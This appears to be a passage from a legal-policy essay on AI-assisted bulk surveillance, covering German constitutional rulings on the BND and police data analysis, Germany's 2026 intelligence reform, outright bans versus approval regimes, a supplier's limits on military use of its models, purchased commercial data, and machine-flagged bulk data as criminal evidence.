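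German constitutional law goes further than the Convention. Reporters Without Borders and seven individuals challenged the law on foreign surveillance by the Federal Intelligence Service (BND) and largely won in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020*.

The German judges accepted that the BND may search foreign communications without suspecting anyone, as the Strasbourg judges did a year later. But they called this an exceptional power, which they could justify only for a foreign intelligence service that cannot act on what it learns by, say, arresting people. They ruled out "global and sweeping surveillance" even for foreign intelligence, and required Parliament to set limits in the statute:

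- It must restrict the volume of data the BND takes from each channel and the geographical area it covers.
- The BND may store traffic data in bulk only from substantially limited flows, and for no more than six months.
- It may not use this power to target German citizens, and it must filter out and delete purely domestic messages.
- A body resembling a court must approve in advance any search aimed at people who may be dangerous or may face action by the authorities. The BND estimated that about 5 per cent of its search terms were of this kind.

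The last requirement is considerably stricter than the 2021 test, under which someone inside the agency may approve a strong selector.

The limit on volume matters most for AI. The German judges did not let Parliament rely on the BND's limited capacity to restrict the volume, because technology changes too quickly. They added that Parliament might also have to regulate algorithms so that independent overseers can review their use.

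### The 2023 judgment on police data analysis

German judges considered automated analysis itself in a case about the police. Hesse had bought the American company Palantir's Gotham platform, which links separate police databases so that officers can search them together. Its police used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year. In about 12,000 of those, they were trying to prevent crimes before any identifiable danger had arisen. Hamburg had a law nearly identical to Hesse's but had not yet used it.

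The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 16 February 2023* (1 BvR 1547/19) found both laws unconstitutional as far as they allowed this early analysis. The police already held the data lawfully, but the judges treated the analysis as a further intrusion because it can produce knowledge that nobody had before. They noted that the older rules on reusing data date from a time when people did most of the reviewing and linking, which limited how much could be done.

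How serious the new intrusion is depends mainly on the data and the method. It is more serious if there is a lot of data, or if the data come from phone tapping or concern people under no suspicion. Looking up a known name is a mild intrusion. An open search for statistical patterns is more serious, and a machine's assessment of how dangerous a particular person is counts as particularly serious. An intrusion is milder if the software finishes a comparison within seconds and nothing further happens to people who do not match.

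The police then need stronger grounds for more serious analysis:

| What the law lets the police do | Grounds it must require |
|---|---|
| Match data in ways that reveal no more than officers could find by hand, only faster | Use within the rules on the data's purpose may be enough |
| Analyse data under statutory limits that keep the intrusion moderate | An identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or an earlier stage of danger to an especially weighty one, such as life |
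| Build detailed profiles or search openly for new suspicions | An identifiable danger to an especially weighty interest |

An identifiable danger requires facts about the particular case that suggest what kind of incident may happen within a foreseeable time and who may be involved.

The police may use self-learning systems, which the German judges equated with AI, only with special procedural safeguards. Such systems can create and refine their own profiles until nobody can easily check them, and the judges cited the EU Court of Justice's ruling on passenger data on this point. A legislature that wants to allow analysis before there is an identifiable danger must expressly exclude self-learning systems in the statute.

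The exclusion is therefore narrower than a ban on AI in policing. The Federal Constitutional Court also did not decide which safeguards would be sufficient for AI, because the complainants had not properly raised the point. It did not explain whether a frozen model still counts as self-learning, but it equated the term with AI, which suggests that it does.

### How the German reasoning differs

Under the 2021 test, the seriousness of an intrusion depends mainly on how far a message has moved through the interception process. In 2023, the German judges asked instead what the software can find out, which suits AI better. By their reasoning, a model that labels everyone on a bearer would be highly intrusive at any stage.

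Both approaches let strong rules make up for weak ones, but the German judges specified more of the trade-off in advance than Strasbourg's global assessment does. Under the German approach, a legislature that wants to allow action on weaker grounds must restrict the data and the methods, and must put the basic restrictions in the statute rather than in an internal manual.

Applying the police judgment to the BND line by line would be a mistake, because requiring an identifiable danger before every search would end the search for unknown threats, which the 2020 judgment expressly allowed abroad. The DSK, the conference of Germany's data protection authorities, still addressed its resolution *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023) to intelligence services as well as the police. Using the same method of reasoning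 for both seems right, because an inference about someone's health reveals the same thing whichever agency draws it. This leaves open how much suspicion each agency needs.

### Germany's reform of 2026

*Bundestag beschließt Nachrichtendienstreform* (2026) reports that the Bundestag passed a large reform of intelligence law on 13 November 2026, by 309 votes to 190. The reform covers the BND and the domestic intelligence service, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution (BfV).

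The German Federal Government's *Intelligence services legislation to be reformed* summarises the cabinet's draft, which included rules for using AI to analyse data. The BND could keep the content of communications for up to six months and data about those communications for up to twelve. Both intelligence services covered by the draft could intervene against some threats, for example by taking down a foreign server before an attack. The Independent Oversight Council would approve particularly intrusive measures in advance. It would also replace the G 10 Commission, whose powers had impressed judges at the European Court of Human Rights in *Weber and Saravia*.

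Two of these provisions are hard to reconcile with the 2020 judgment. The twelve-month period is double the limit on storing bulk traffic data. The Government says the change puts Germany on an equal footing with its partners, which explains why it wants the power but does not answer the constitutional objection. The judges also justified surveillance without suspicion partly on the ground that the BND had no operational powers. Switching off a server is much less drastic than arresting someone, so that justification may survive, but a complainant can now argue that it no longer holds.

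Buchheim and Harnisch (2026), in *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?*, criticise the AI powers in particular. ("Zeitenwende", or turning point, refers to the change in German security policy after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.) They argue that the bill treats urgency as a kind of magic formula that releases it from established requirements for responsible state decision-making. They also find it hard to understand why the BND and the BfV face different limits, when the BfV deserves the stricter control. A domestic service watches people whom the German state can easily reach, so a wrong label can do them more immediate harm.

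In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste*, a legal opinion for the civil rights organisation GFF, Schantz (2026) complained that the consultation on the 707-page draft was unreasonably short.

Police powers are growing too. Baden-Württemberg authorised automated analysis for its police in November 2025. A 2026 federal bill would allow automated data analysis and the comparison of biometric data with data on the internet, and a companion bill would make automated analysis a central tool of the Federal Criminal Police Office. In mid-2026, GFF still had complaints pending at the Federal Constitutional Court against the rules in Bavaria and Hesse.

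### Whether to prohibit some uses outright

The German cases show why some people prefer a prohibition to another layer of approval. A judge can check from dates alone whether an agency kept traffic data for seven months, but needs a model's error rates, its training data and a good deal of technical help to decide whether the model is proportionate.

Prohibitions also do not depend on the agency being candid. MI5 misled both its supervisor and a tribunal, and an agency that can do that can probably get a poor model past an approval panel. Misleading the panel would help it less if the statute forbade the model's purpose. In 2021, Judge Pinto de Albuquerque wanted a rule of this sort that would have limited bulk interception to strong selectors aimed at suspects. The AI Act bars police from using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits,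 but it exempts intelligence agencies.

The agencies and their governments have a serious reply. Hesse told the German judges that investigators face growing amounts of data in many formats, and that ordinary searches miss connections, especially when time is short. The judges accepted that no less intrusive method would work equally well. *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* (Hausding, 2026) reports that Nina Warken, the minister responsible for the BND, said in the Bundestag debate on the 2026 reform that Germany had too often relied on partners for its security. A country that bans a technique but asks an ally for the results may protect nobody's privacy and lose control of how the ally gets them.

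A ban can also make surveillance more intrusive. If GCHQ could not use models to sort messages, it might assign more people to read them. The definitions a ban relies on also quickly become outdated. A ban on "self-learning systems" might cover a harmless spam filter that updates itself, while leaving it unclear whether a very capable language model that does not update itself is covered.

These are good arguments against banning techniques, but much weaker ones against banning particular results. Parliament could forbid an agency to record conclusions about the health, religion, politics or sex life of anyone it has no specific reason to suspect. The agency could still use any model it liked to look for bombs. An inspector could check much of the agency's compliance with the ban by looking at what its database contains.

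Such a ban would need to cover questions as well as records, because a language model can answer "who on this list is ill and short of money?" from the original messages even if no one has stored a label. An inspector could find such a question in a complete query log.

An agency might object that it sometimes needs this information, for instance to warn officials whose debts make them easy for a foreign state to recruit. That is a legitimate purpose, but the agency could start with staff who hold sensitive posts and check them openly, without inferring the finances of everyone whose communications pass through a cable. A harder case is an attack that seems imminent, when the only lead is that the attacker recently left a particular clinic. A narrow emergency exception, with independent approval and automatic deletion, would deal with this, but it would also make the rule less firm.

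Fixed limits can also change. Germany's constitutional court set the six-month limit, and six years later the government proposed doubling it. Anyone who challenges the new period may wait years for a ruling, as the court rejected the 2016 law only in 2020. Still, the conflict between the proposal and the ruling is easy to see because the limit is a number. If the court had required only "appropriate" storage periods, the government could have called twelve months appropriate, and critics would have found it much harder to show a conflict.

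### Limits set by the supplier

Companies that make AI models can impose their own limits on how the models are used. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, asked the US Department of Defense for assurances that the department would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the dispute ended up in court.

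Anthropic challenged this in two courts, with opposite results. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that in August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the Government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company sought a rehearing on 13 October. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

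The majority's concern has some merit. In 2023 the German judges raised a similar one from the perspective of the people whose data the police hold. They said that if the police use software from private companies or foreign states, outsiders might manipulate or obtain data without anyone noticing. A supplier that can block mass surveillance by changing a model remotely could use the same access to hide a threat or to favour its own government.

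A supplier's limits are a poor substitute for the 2021 safeguards. A company can rewrite its terms when it needs the revenue, and an agency that dislikes the terms can buy another model. The company may not be able to see what a customer does on a classified network, and it has no duty to hear complaints from people the customer has watched. Anthropic's condition would have protected Americans, but not the sender in Manchester or the friend in Karachi.

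Limits in a supplier's contract can still do some good. When a supplier refuses a use, it makes public a dispute that the agency would otherwise settle in private, and the supplier's engineers may know better than any judge what a model will do with a million emails. It would probably be best to put the limit in law and use the contract to enforce it. For instance, the contract could require the supplier to deliver a version that an independent inspector has tested and that the supplier cannot then alter.

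### Data that nobody intercepted

An agency can learn much the same things by buying data as by intercepting messages.

When a phone app has space for an advertisement, it can send a description of the user to many potential advertisers, who bid for the space in a fraction of a second. The description often includes the phone's location and an identifier for the phone. Bidders can keep this information even if they lose the auction, and brokers collect and resell it. Although the identifier is not a name, a phone that spends every night at one address and every weekday at another usually belongs to one identifiable person, and a model can work out who that is for millions of phones.

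Thorsten Wetzling of interface, a European think tank on technology policy, said before the German reform that the BND may access "troves of commercially-sourced data without a sufficient legal mandate". In the United States, advisers to the Director of National Intelligence warned in a report released in 2023 that commercial data now include information on nearly everyone that is as sensitive as what agencies could once obtain only by targeting a person, if at all.

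Article 8 also applies when an agency buys data, because storing private data is itself an interference. But the 2021 judgment does not directly address which safeguards the agency needs in that case. The body that authorises interception has to consider the bearers (the communication links to be intercepted), but a purchase involves no bearers, and a private company has already collected the data.

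The obvious solution is to apply the safeguards from the point of purchase. An independent body would approve the dataset and its purpose, and the rules on selection, examination, storage and review would then apply. Britain comes fairly close, because its rules on bulk personal datasets depend on what an agency keeps, not on how it obtained the data. The safeguards are justified even though any advertiser can buy the same data without a judge's permission, because agencies, unlike advertisers, can combine the data with intercepted messages and use them to decide whom to put under surveillance.

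Open-source collection, the gathering of public material such as social media posts, is easier to defend because people who post publicly expect strangers to read what they write, though they may not expect a state to keep all of it. In *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000), the Court held that even public information can fall within private life when the authorities systematically collect and store it. That principle was already hard to apply when an officer had to read the posts, and an AI agent can now go through fifteen years of someone's comments, photographs and reviews in minutes and write a character sketch.

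British dataset rules may not cover an AI agent that browses the live internet and keeps only a two-page sketch of a person, because this leaves no dataset for a Judicial Commissioner to approve. A sensible threshold would be the point when the agency tells the agent to profile a particular person, since the sketch intrudes about as much as the same two pages produced by searching intercepted messages.

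### Bulk data as evidence in criminal trials

The 2021 test governs how an agency passes material to the police, but not whether a court may use that material to convict someone. That depends mostly on the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the Convention.

The Court dealt with a large example in *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). Turkey's intelligence agency had given prosecutors data it obtained from the server of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. Turkish courts treated use of the app as almost automatic proof of membership of an armed terrorist organisation, and convicted Yalçınkaya, a teacher, mainly on this basis. The Court found several violations, partly because he had no effective way to challenge the data. The Turkish courts had withheld the raw data without explaining why and had not answered his requests for an independent examination.

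The EU Court of Justice took a similar position in 2024 on EncroChat, an encrypted phone network that French police hacked in 2020, collecting messages from users in many countries. It ruled that a criminal court must disregard such evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to decisively influence the findings of fact.

Neither case involved a trained model, but a model would make the defendant's position worse. A person accused of using an app can argue that the phone belonged to someone else. To challenge a score, someone accused because a model rated his messages at 0.93 would need the model, its error rates and the messages it did not flag, and the agency would resist handing over any of them. Courts could avoid this problem by treating a score only as a lead and requiring prosecutors to prove the case with evidence the defendant can examine. English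 law already goes further and generally keeps intercepted material out of criminal trials.

A lead can still bring police to someone's door, and the 2020 German judgment sets a clearer rule for passing data to the police than the 2021 test does. The BND may give the police personal data from bulk surveillance only to protect especially weighty interests, and only with specific indications of a danger or specific grounds for suspecting a crime. It must also make a formal decision and record the legal basis. A flag from a model that is right once in 112 times would not meet that standard, so an analyst would have to find better grounds in the messages before contacting the police.
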